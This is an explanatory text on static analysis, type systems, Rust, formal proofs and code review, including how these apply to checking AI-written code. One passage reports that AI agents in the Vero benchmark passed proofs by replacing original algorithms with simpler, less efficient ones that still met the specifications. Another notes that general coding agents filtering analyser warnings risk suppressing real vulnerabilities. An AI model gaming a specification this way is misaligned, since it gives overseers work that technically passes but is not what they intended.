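In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. For example, a tool can easily check whether a program's text contains the word "open", but no tool can determine for every program whether it ever opens a file outside /safedir.

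The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can determine, for every program P and input x, whether P eventually finishes on x. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program opens a file outside /safedir. Someone who wanted to know whether P finishes on x could give the tool this function:

```python
def trap():
    simulate(P, x)
    open("/etc/passwd")
```

Here `simulate` carries out P's steps without touching any real files, so `trap` opens /etc/passwd if and only if P finishes. The tool's verdict on `trap` would therefore reveal whether P finishes, which contradicts Turing's result. Any real tool for this question must miss some violations, raise some false alarms or run forever on some programs.

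The theorem does not limit how well a tool can do on the programs people write. Designers of sound tools usually accept false alarms and try to make them rare.

### An interval analysis of a loop

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, replaces a variable's exact values with an approximation that includes all of them. One of the simplest approximations is an interval [l, h], which contains every whole number from l to h. Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis Part 5*, list array-bounds checking among its applications. This C program fills an array with alternating zeros and ones:

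```c
int a[10];
int i = 0;
while (i < 10) {
    a[i] = 0;
    a[i + 1] = 1;
    i = i + 2;
}
```

The array has ten elements, a[0] to a[9], and writing to a[10] would corrupt other memory. The program is safe because i takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 inside the loop, so the highest index the program uses is 9.

An interval analysis starts with i in [0, 0] and computes what one pass through the loop does to that interval. It then merges the result with [0, 0], since the program may be on its first pass or a later one, and repeats until the interval stops changing.

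| Round | i before the test | i inside the loop, after the test i < 10 | i after adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [2, 2] |
| 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [2, 4] |
| 3 | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | [2, 6] |
| 4 | [0, 6] | [0, 6] | [2, 8] |
| 5 | [0, 8] | [0, 8] | [2, 10] |
| 6 | [0, 10] | [0, 9] | [2, 11] |
| 7 | [0, 11] | [0, 9] | [2, 11] |

An eighth round would repeat the seventh, so the analysis stops. Its result holds for any number of passes, because i starts in [0, 11] and any pass that begins with i in that interval also ends with i in it.

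The first write uses index i, which lies in [0, 9] inside the loop. All ten values are valid indices, so the analysis proves this write safe. The second uses i + 1, which lies in [1, 10]. Since 10 is not a valid index, the analysis warns about a harmless write. The error arose in round 6, when the test removed 10 from [0, 10] and left 9 as the largest value. The variable i is never 9 because it is always even, but an interval cannot record that.

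A second approximation that records whether i is even would remove the false alarm, since the largest even number in [0, 9] is 8. It would not help with a loop that counts in threes. Each such refinement takes extra computing time and helps only with certain programs.

Analysing a loop that counts to a million in twos would take about half a million rounds. Analysers avoid this by widening, which replaces a growing bound with a much larger one. *Interval Analysis and Widening*, from an EPFL course, suggests jumping to constants that appear in the program. The analysis can then narrow the result. If the upper bound in the example jumps to infinity, the test still cuts the interval to [0, 9], adding 2 gives [2, 11], and merging gives [0, 11] as before.

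### Taint tracking

An analyser can look for path traversal using taint tracking, which replaces each value with a label that records only whether an outsider could have influenced it. The rules list the sources of untrusted data, the sensitive operations that such data must not reach, and the safeguards that make it acceptable.

In the /safedir function, the visitor's path is a source and opening a file is a sensitive operation. The analyser labels `path` as tainted. `startswith` returns true or false but does not change the path, so the label stays. If it returns false, the function stops with an error. Otherwise, the tainted path reaches `open`, and the analyser raises a warning.

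That warning is correct, but the same rules would also flag a properly repaired function, because the label records only where the path came from. A better rule would use a third label, "resolved", for a path whose dots the program has worked out, and accept a prefix test only on a resolved path. This rule would flag the original function and accept one that resolves the path first. But it would also accept OpenStack's supposedly correct example, which resolved the path and still let visitors into neighbouring directories. To catch that mistake, the rule would have to distinguish a test for "/safedir" from one for "/safedir/".

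The function alone does not show that `path` comes from a visitor, so the analyser also has to follow data from one function to another. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that in some categories of bug, including security issues, more than half the fixes were for bugs that spanned several functions.

Someone also has to list the sources and sensitive operations in every library a program uses. The IRIS system uses a language model to infer them, then passes them to a conventional analyser. According to *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025), IRIS with GPT-4 detected 28 more vulnerabilities than the analyser CodeQL and lowered the share of false warnings by five percentage points.

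### Why most industrial tools are unsound

Some language features make a sound analysis nearly useless. JavaScript's `eval` runs text as code, and the program may not assemble that text until it runs. A sound tool would have to assume that `eval` could do anything, so it would warn about much of the program. Practical tools often assume that `eval` does nothing unless they can work out the text in advance.

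*In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) introduced the word "soundy" for analyses that cover most of a language soundly but deliberately ignore a few difficult features. Its authors, specialists in the field, knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that avoided this compromise. The compromise matters because few large JavaScript programs entirely avoid `eval`, which is one such feature. When a soundy tool reports no problems, that result is guaranteed only for programs that do not use the features it ignores, and the authors complain that research papers often mention these features only in passing.

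*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), written by Coverity's engineers, describes the company's analyser, one of the first commercial ones to be widely used. They aimed to find as many serious bugs as possible with few false alarms, and did not try to prove that code was free of errors. The tool could skip a function or a whole file that was too hard to analyse. For years it did not report errors in parallel code, because users could not follow the explanations.

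The simple checks that remained were still valuable. An engineer wrote one of them as a quick exercise to learn how the tool worked. It found a line in the X Window System, which draws windows on Unix computers, that compared `geteuid` rather than `geteuid()` with 0. Without the brackets, the line tested the function's memory address instead of the user's identity, which let any local user take full control of the machine.

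Unsoundness also makes it hard to notice when a tool stops working properly, because nobody sees the warnings it fails to raise. A fault in Coverity's early research version made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months.

### What Astrée proves about flight software

A sound tool can avoid false alarms if it handles only a restricted kind of program. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes a tool that looks for run-time errors, such as division by zero and access outside an array, in C programs that do not request memory while running and have no functions that call themselves. Much aircraft control software meets these restrictions.

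In November 2003, Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's main flight control software, a 132,000-line program, had no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. Astrée later did the same for the A380's control code in 14 hours, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019).

Restricting the language was not enough to achieve this. Flight software often stores the result of a test, such as whether X is zero, and checks that stored result before dividing by X. An analysis that tracks X and the stored result separately misses the connection between them and raises a false alarm. Astrée's developers added approximations for such connections and for the digital filters common in control software. Even so, Airbus engineers had to eliminate a small number of initial false alarms, as Souyris and Delmas describe in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée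 on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*.

The proof does not show that the software steers the aircraft correctly. Astrée can check for run-time errors, such as crashes, without a separate specification. It can also check assertions, but engineers have to supply them.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a program has 10,000 points where a certain flaw could occur, and 20 of them have it. A tool that detects 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 2% of the other points will find 16 flaws and raise about 200 false alarms (2% of 9,980). Only about 7% of its warnings (16 of about 216) will be correct.

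Bayes' rule applies to static analysis as it does to test suites. When flaws are rare, the share of warnings that are real depends mostly on how often the tool flags code that has no flaw.

| Alarm rate on sound points | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 62% |
| 0.04% | 4 | 80% |

"False-positive rate" can mean the share of sound points that a tool flags, which is 2% in this example, or the share of its warnings that are false, which is 93%. Coverity's engineers, using the second measure, found that users tended to ignore the tool when more than 30% of its warnings were false, and they aimed for less than 20%. To meet that target, a tool with the detection rate in the example would have to flag fewer than 0.04% of sound points instead of 2%. Similarly, the École Normale Supérieure notes that in Astrée's task,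 false alarms on just 1% of 100,000 operations would mean 1,000 warnings to investigate.

Even the poor tool in the example saves a great deal of work, because a reviewer can find 16 of the 20 flaws by reading 216 warnings instead of examining 10,000 points. But it is hard to persuade someone to keep reading warnings after a dozen false alarms in a row.

### Why developers ignore warnings

*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 20 developers. All of them considered such tools beneficial, but 14 complained about the output, including the number of false alarms and the way tools presented them. Nineteen said that tools did not explain well enough what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do about it. The sample was small and came mostly from one large company, but Coverity's engineers had seen the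 same problem among their customers, where users commonly labelled a warning false when they did not understand it. One programmer insisted that the C standard permits writing one element past the end of an array, which it does not.

Google had a similar experience with FindBugs, a tool for Java, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). During a special week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the others were real bugs that nobody thought important enough to fix.

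Google now shows most warnings either as compiler errors or as comments during code review. Compiler errors must be easy to fix and must never flag correct code. The review comments appear through a system called Tricorder, where up to 10% may be "effective false positives", meaning warnings on which the developer takes no useful action. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and Google disables a check that draws too many complaints until its authors improve it. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

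An effective false positive can be a correct warning that the developer misunderstood. One Google check warned about extra arguments to a function that fills in placeholders in a text. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong, but it was right each time because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The complaints stopped when the team added this fact to the message, without changing the analysis.

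Facebook found that timing mattered too. Its tool Infer first ran overnight, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of its findings to suitable developers, who fixed almost none of them. When the same analysis ran during code review, developers fixed more than 70%. The team attributed the difference partly to developers still having the code in mind. In its usual mode, the new version also reported only problems that the change under review had introduced, so developers were no longer looking at old code that someone else might have written.

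Facebook tolerates more false alarms for security flaws because missing one does more harm and its security engineers can screen the alarms first. Its taint-tracking tool Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs the company recorded, more than either manual security reviews or outside researchers found. The true share is probably lower, because the total leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

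### Language models that screen the warnings

Language models can do some of this screening by reading the code around each warning and discarding the warnings that look false. SAST-Genius cut the false alarms of the analyser Semgrep from 225 to 20 (91%), according to its developers. Conventional analysers still have an advantage over models that search for flaws on their own. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), the analysers SonarQube and CodeQL had the smallest shares of false warnings, and the language model DeepSeek V3 had the largest.

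A fall in false alarms means little without a count of the real warnings the model discarded. In the earlier example, removing 91% of the 200 false alarms would leave about 18. If the model kept all 16 real warnings, 47% of the remaining 34 would be real. If it discarded four of the 16, 40% of the remaining 30 would be real, and a developer reading the list would hardly notice the difference. But the share of flaws detected would fall from 80% to 60%.

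*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the evidence on real flaws lost when false alarms are filtered out. Some industrial systems that combine an analyser with a language model remove most false alarms while keeping most real flaws. General-purpose coding agents can also remove most false alarms but risk suppressing real vulnerabilities. These evaluations measure only the final result, so they do not show whether a model examined the code properly or was influenced by the analyser's report.

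One way to reduce the risk is to use the model to prepare the evidence and a static analyser to judge it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents EVIDENT, a system that does this for warnings about kernel drivers, the parts of an operating system that control devices. For each warning, GPT-5.5 writes a harness, a small program that sets up the conditions in which the suspicious code runs. The analyser Frama-C then uses abstract interpretation to check whether the error can occur under those conditions. A harness that omits a condition that can occur in practice could hide a bug, so EVIDENT validates each harness first.

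The study tests each method on 160 false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs, and counts both the false alarms the method removes and the bugs it wrongly filters out. Forty bugs are too few to show that a filter is safe. If a method kept all 40, and they were a random sample of real bugs, it could still discard up to 7% of real bugs, at 95% confidence.

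## Type systems, memory-safe languages and proofs as checkers of generated code

A static analyser has to work with the code programmers give it, which often lacks the information needed to tell safe code from unsafe code. Language designers can require programmers to supply that information, and have the compiler reject any program whose safety it cannot confirm. Because of Rice's theorem, such a compiler must also reject some harmless programs. Programmers can't ignore these false alarms as they can an analyser's warnings, because they have to change a rejected program before they can run it.

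A team could use this for the /safedir function. Many languages let them define a type, say `SafePath`, whose values only one function can create. That function first resolves a path and confirms that it leads into /safedir. If the function that opens files accepts only a `SafePath`, code that skips the check does not compile. Reviewers still have to examine the function that creates these values and confirm that nothing opens files another way, but they can skip most of the code in between.

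### Type soundness

A type system is a set of rules that assign types, such as number or text, to the parts of a program. It is sound if a program that passes the type checker can never get stuck, meaning that it never reaches a state for which the language defines no next step. Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen introduced the standard way to prove this in 1994. Write e : T if expression e has type T, and e → e′ if one step of execution turns e into e′. The proof has two parts:

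- Progress: if e : T, then e is either a finished value or can take a step to some e′.
- Preservation: if e : T and e → e′, then e′ : T.

For example, `if 2 < 3 then 4 + 1 else 0` has the type number, because its condition is true or false and both branches are numbers. It evaluates in steps to `if true then 4 + 1 else 0`, then `4 + 1`, then `5`. Progress guarantees that each expression before `5` can take a step. Preservation guarantees that the expression after each step still has the type number, so progress applies again. A well-typed program therefore never gets stuck, however long it runs. The type checker rejects `true + 1`, which is stuck because the language has no rule for adding a truth value to a number.

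The type checker also rejects `if 2 < 3 then 5 else true + 1`, which would always return 5. Designers accept this false alarm because checking each branch separately is fast and doesn't require the compiler to work out which one will run.

The guarantee covers only the states that a language's designers count as stuck. Many languages define division by zero as an error that stops the program, so a well-typed program can still crash. It can also run forever or return the wrong number. C guarantees much less, because a C program that compiles can use memory it has already freed. The C standard calls this undefined behaviour and sets no limits on what happens next.

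### A use-after-free that Rust rejects

This C fragment stores a list of scores, remembers where the first one is, and then makes the list longer:

```c
int *scores = malloc(2 * sizeof(int));
scores[0] = 90;
int *first = &scores[0];
scores = realloc(scores, 1000 * sizeof(int));
printf("%d\n", *first);
```

If the list has no room to grow where it is, `realloc` copies it elsewhere and frees the old memory. The last line then reads freed memory, which may hold something else. This is a use-after-free, and attackers can sometimes use one to take control of a program. A C compiler may warn about an example this short, but it still builds the program. A test may also pass if the list happens to grow in place.

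Rust is a language for the same kind of low-level work as C. A Rust programmer might write:

```rust
let mut scores = vec![90, 85];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(70);
println!("{}", first);
```

Here `&` creates a reference to the first score, and `push` adds a score, which may move the list. The compiler rejects this program because it breaks Rust's rules on ownership and borrowing. Every value has one owner, and Rust frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the reference must not outlive it. At any moment, either several references may read a value or a single one may change it. In the example, `first` borrows the list for reading until the last line, so `push` cannot change it on the line before. If the programmer prints the score before calling `push`, the program compiles.

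The same rules prevent data races, in which parallel parts of a program access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them changes it. They also cause false alarms. If the list had already reserved space for a third score, `push` would not move the list, but Rust would still reject the program.

### Unsafe blocks and what RustBelt proved

Some useful code has to break these rules, such as the code for a lock, which lets several threads take turns changing one value. Rust therefore lets programmers mark a block as `unsafe` and use pointers inside it that the compiler does not track. Most other checks still apply there. The standard libraries contain many such blocks, and their developers say that code outside the blocks cannot cause a memory error by calling the libraries' public functions.

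Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018), in *RustBelt*, gave the first formal proof of this for a realistic part of the language. They could not use progress and preservation, because that method assumes a fixed set of typing rules, and each library with unsafe code in effect adds its own. They instead defined each type by a logical condition on how code may safely use its values. Then they proved three things with the proof assistant Coq:

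1. Rust's ordinary typing rules follow from these conditions.
2. A program whose parts all meet the conditions has no undefined behaviour.
3. Several standard libraries with unsafe code, including Rust's main lock, meet their conditions.

Ordinary Rust code therefore needs no proof of its own, and anyone who writes a new library with unsafe code can work out exactly what they have to prove about it. Jung and colleagues' proof covers a simplified model of Rust, which omits some features and simplifies how parallel threads share memory. While studying the model, they found a previously unknown flaw in Rust itself.

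### Memory errors in Android

Google has been writing more and more of Android's new low-level code in Rust instead of C++. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

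Rust is probably not the only cause of the fall. Google's own developers added much less Rust than C++ until 2024, by which time most of the fall had happened. They had also been writing less new C++, and the older code had gone through more years of repair.

The density of vulnerabilities is more direct evidence. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. One case is very little data, but the upper limit on the expected number at 95% confidence is about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure.

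The comparison has other weaknesses. People have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code, and developers chose which components to write in Rust. It is hard to see how these could account for a factor of several hundred, especially as Rust's rules exist to prevent this kind of error. About 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If that code had as many vulnerabilities per line as C, it alone should contain about 200.

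Vander Stoep also reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The changes compared were similar in size and came from overlapping groups of Google developers. But the tasks were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from easier tasks or more careful developers.

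### What a memory-safe language does not catch

More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities now have other causes. Many of the defects described earlier compile in Rust without complaint:

- Missing authorization. A function that gives any customer's invoices to anyone who asks is well typed.
- Path traversal. The /safedir function has the same two holes when written in Rust. Comparing paths with the `starts_with` method of Rust's `Path` type closes only the one for neighbouring directories.
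- Injection. A database command and a visitor's name are both text, so a program can join them.
- Leaks through running time. A password check that stops at the first wrong letter reveals as much in Rust as in Python.
- Denial of service. Rust stops a program that reads past the end of an array, which protects the memory but lets an attacker shut down a server by triggering the error.
- Arithmetic overflow. By default, Rust checks for it in the builds that developers use for debugging but not in the ones they release.

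A team can turn some of these into type errors, as with `SafePath`. For example, the function that deletes accounts could require a value that only the administrator login can create. But someone has to decide that only administrators may delete accounts, since a compiler can't.

### Generated code that compiles and generated code that works

A compiler is a convenient checker for AI-written code because it is fast and needs no tests. It can also check code while the model is still writing it. In constrained decoding, a checker examines each token (a short piece of text) that the model proposes and rejects it if no continuation could lead to a valid program.

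*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with the type rules of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. The model's next choice, `, 10)`, would not compile. The checker searches for operations that turn a number into text and finds `.toString()`, which the model then uses. An ordinary compiler could not do this, because it checks only complete programs.

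Type errors made up about 94% of the compilation errors in the experiments, and the method removed more than half of all compilation errors. The number of correct programs rose much less. The table gives results for the weakest and strongest of the six models on HumanEval, with four attempts at each of 159 tasks. In the repair rows, the models received 292 programs that did not compile and the compiler's error messages, and tried to fix the programs without constrained decoding.

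| Model and task | Programs that compile | Programs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary writing | 83.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, constrained writing | 93.1% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, repair | 33.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, ordinary writing | 97.3% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, constrained writing | 99.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, repair | 87.7% | 65.4% |

With constrained decoding, only two of Qwen's 636 programs failed to compile, but about 116 failed the tests. Compilation errors were never this model's main problem, so removing nearly all of them could not help much. All six models are small and old by today's standards, and stronger models make fewer compilation errors.

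Constrained decoding can also make code worse. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on the same six models and found that they usually produced more correct programs without constraints. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen solved 82.3% of the HumanEval tasks without constraints and 72.3% with them. The checker supports only part of TypeScript, so it rejects some valid code, such as a function that calls another defined later in the file. The model then has to continue with code it would rarely generate otherwise, and sometimes it produces rambling output until it runs out of time.

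The two studies disagree mainly because they used the checker differently. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraints and applied them only to the rest, so the checker's false alarms could not spoil a program that already compiled. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraints from the start. They also tested a grammar-only checker, which raised no false alarms and improved correctness by 2.5% to 54%, with the smallest model gaining most.

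### Translating C into Rust

If Rust prevents so many vulnerabilities, an obvious use of AI is to translate old C programs into it. The US defence research agency DARPA aims to automate this through its TRACTOR programme. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the translated code should be as good as a skilled Rust developer's.

A C-to-Rust translation can compile without being safe or correct, so TRACTOR's evaluators measure safety and correctness separately. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) count a translation as correct if it behaves like the compiled C program on every test input, but they stress that this is not a proof. For safety, they count the operations that need an unsafe block, since a translator could otherwise put the whole program inside one. This count still needs interpretation, because one team's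 translation contained a safe version of a function and an unsafe wrapper that did all the work itself without ever calling the safe version.

Developers often report high success rates for their translators based on their own tests. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, surveyed 34 systems that use language models and found only one whose developers had tried its checker on translations known to be wrong. For eleven of the systems, developers had released both the C and the Rust in runnable form. Hassnain ran both versions on new inputs and counted a difference only where the C program had no undefined behaviour.

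All eleven systems had released defective translations, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which caused crashes or wrong outputs on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations, and in 81 of these cases the check had never compared the original program with its translation on an input that reveals the defect. The true number of defects is probably higher, because Hassnain's tests caught only 20% to 91% of deliberately planted bugs, depending on the system.

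Translated code can be memory-safe and still give wrong results, as it did in two cases. In the first, a C function computes n(2n − 1), but the Rust version, produced by a system called VERT, adds up a series that comes to n². For n = 3, the C function returns 15 and the Rust version returns 9. According to VERT's records, the translation passed two checks, including one by a model checker, a tool that examines every input up to some limit. In the released version, the model checker never reached the line that compares the results. Reaching it would not have exposed the error, because the model checker ran the C function only on 0 and 1, where the two formulas agree. In the second case, a translation of the Unix program `tail` printed the last three lines of a file when asked for the last three bytes.

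Rewriting working programs in another language is still difficult for newer models. In late October 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark of this task, scored 69.8%.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A proof can cover inputs that tests miss. After rewriting a C parser in Rust, the company Runtime Verification compared the two versions by fuzzing. It then proved in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, that the Rust version never has undefined behaviour. The proof does not rule out the parser stopping with an error or running forever.

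A formal proof is a list of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding the steps may take years, but a program can check them just by applying the rules. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could check by reading.

George Necula described proof-carrying code in 1997. An operating system that has to run code from a stranger publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory the code may touch, and the stranger sends the code with a proof that it follows the policy. The receiving computer works out from the code a formula that must be true for the code to be safe, then checks that the proof establishes it. It doesn't need to trust the stranger or know how they found the proof. If someone alters the code on the way, either the check fails or the altered code is also safe. The method works equally well when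 a language model wrote the code and the proof.

Proving that code is correct can take much more work than writing it. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the seL4 operating system kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write. Proving that it met its specification took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods. A computer can recheck the finished proof without human help. The original proof assumed that the compiler, some low-level code and the hardware worked correctly.

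In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues described Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. It found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, including many in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM. They also tested CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues with a proof that its output behaves as the C program requires. Csmith found some errors in CompCert, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. After CompCert's developers fixed these, Yang and colleagues found no more wrongly compiled code in about six years of processor time.

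The proof checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made a very short, bogus proof of the theorem appear valid in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers try to limit this risk by keeping the part that checks proofs, called the kernel, small. Anyone can also write another kernel and submit it to a public site, according to slides from Lean (2026). Checking a proof with several kernels makes it less likely that a bogus one will be accepted, though separately written programs sometimes share mistakes.

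### Models that write code with proofs

Writing proofs has taken too much work for most software, but language models may change that. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code and proof. Each model had at least five tries per task and received error messages after each failure. The tasks typically needed fewer than 100 lines.

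| Language | How it proves code correct | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | An automatic solver fills in most steps | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust) | An automatic solver, with machine-level details such as overflow | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | The author supplies the steps, with some automation | 17.9% | 27% |

The tasks differed somewhat between languages, so the table is not a pure language comparison. Models improved quickly. On an older benchmark, where they only had to add proofs to existing Dafny programs, the best result rose from 68% to 89% in just over a year, and all models combined reached 96%.

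Whole software projects are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications within the limit of 90 minutes per project, but it completed only 27 projects. The specifications it failed to prove often depended on facts about the whole project that it had not discovered. Newer models probably do better.

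Agents sometimes made the proof easier by choosing a simpler algorithm than the original. Ye and colleagues found five such cases, all of which met the specifications but were less efficient. The proof checker accepted them because the specifications did not require speed.

### Proofs of the wrong specification

A proof is only as useful as its specification. This Dafny program has to meet only the first of the two sorting assertions described earlier, that the result is in order:

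```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line states this condition, and Dafny accepts the program because an empty list satisfies it. The second assertion, that the result contains the same items as the input, is also easy to get wrong.

| Requirements on the result | A wrong result for [3, 3, 1] that meets them |
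|---|---|
| In order | [] |
| In order, with the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, with the same length and the same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, with each value as often as in the input | None |

A specification can also be vacuous. If `Sort` were required to work only on lists with fewer than zero items, Dafny would accept any code, because no such list exists.

The opposite mistake, a specification that no program can meet, is easier to discover because every attempt at a proof fails. Vero lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. A specification that is too weak doesn't cause proofs to fail. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.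 In roughly a quarter of the sample, then, the model had proved something other than what the benchmark's designers intended.

Verified systems also fail in areas their proofs don't cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that coordinate several computers, all with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The verified parts had relied on false assumptions. MIT's lecture notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, list where such assumptions can fail, including in the operating system, the proof tools and the specification itself. But Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although such errors were common in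 comparable systems without proofs.

The Lean slides describe a recent case in which an AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. But the theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that left all data unchanged would satisfy it. The translation also had to pass zlib's tests.

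kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break this program by fuzzing. In 105 million runs, according to an extract on jmason.ie (2026), the program's own code produced no memory errors at all. The fuzzing did find two bugs that the proof did not cover. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on, which is written in C++.

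## How well people find defects by reading code

Even after code compiles, passes its tests and meets a formal specification, someone still has to decide whether the specification was right and whether other programmers will be able to maintain the code. Most teams do this during code review. A colleague reads the proposed change, works out what it does, compares that with what it should do, and then approves it or asks for corrections.

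To measure how well reviewers find defects, researchers need code with known defects, either ones they planted or recorded mistakes by the original programmers. They can then measure the share of defects each reviewer reports, the number of false alarms and the time taken. In everyday work nobody knows how many defects a change contains, so studies of ordinary review can only count what reviewers comment on.

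### Fagan's inspections

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal way of reading code that IBM had adopted. A team usually has four members: a moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. Each member first studies the material alone. The team then meets, and one member explains the material, covering every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. They record the errors but do not discuss how to fix them, because Fagan thought teams worked best with one objective at a time. The programmer then corrects the errors, and the moderator checks the corrections.

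Fagan's best-known figure is that inspections of the design and code found 82% of the known errors in a program of 4,439 statements, written by two programmers at the insurance company Aetna. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, early testing found another eight, and nobody found any more in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. This was only one program, and because the inspections came before the tests, errors that either method would have caught were counted as found by inspection.

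Inspections also take a lot of time. For operating systems and similar code, Fagan suggested preparing at 125 lines an hour and inspecting at 150. At those rates, four people would spend a total of about 59 hours on 1,000 lines, not counting fixes. The Aetna team worked four to six times faster. Fagan still reported a net saving, because an error could cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix late in a project as early on.

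### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran a fairer comparison between reading and testing. They recruited 42 students and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors, and gave them short programs with known faults. There were four programs, of 145 to 365 lines, with 34 faults in total. Each person worked on three of them, using a different method for each:

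- Code reading. The reader works out what each small piece of the program does, combines these into a description of the whole, and compares it with the specification.
- Functional testing. The tester chooses inputs from the specification without seeing the code.
- Structural testing. The tester chooses inputs that run every statement, and sees the specification only when judging the results.

The professionals' three programs had an average of 9.3 faults each.

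| Method | Faults found per program | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Functional testing | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Structural testing | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The professionals found the most faults by reading, even though the code had no comments and they were more used to functional testing. One group of students found similar numbers of faults by reading and functional testing, and fewer by structural testing. In the other group of students, the three methods did not differ significantly.

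People missed many faults with every method, finding half of those in a program on average. The professionals also found about half, but believed they had found 75%. Code readers judged their own success best, in that those who thought they had found more faults usually had. Functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results.

The testers missed some faults because no test triggered them. They also failed to notice wrong output for about 30% of the faults that their own tests had made visible.

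Readers and testers also found different kinds of faults. Readers found nearly half of the interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, while neither group of testers found more than about a third. Functional testers were better at finding faults that send the program down the wrong branch. A team that uses both reading and testing should therefore catch more faults than a team that uses one method twice.

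### Later experiments disagree

Gómez, Cortés-Verdín and Pardo (2017), in *Efficiency of Software Testing Techniques*, list 17 related experiments since 1982, whose results conflict. In their own replication, code reading and two kinds of testing did not differ significantly in faults found per hour, but the rate did differ significantly between programs. When they combined their results with those of seven earlier experiments, the two kinds of testing performed alike, while the results for reading seemed to depend on other circumstances.

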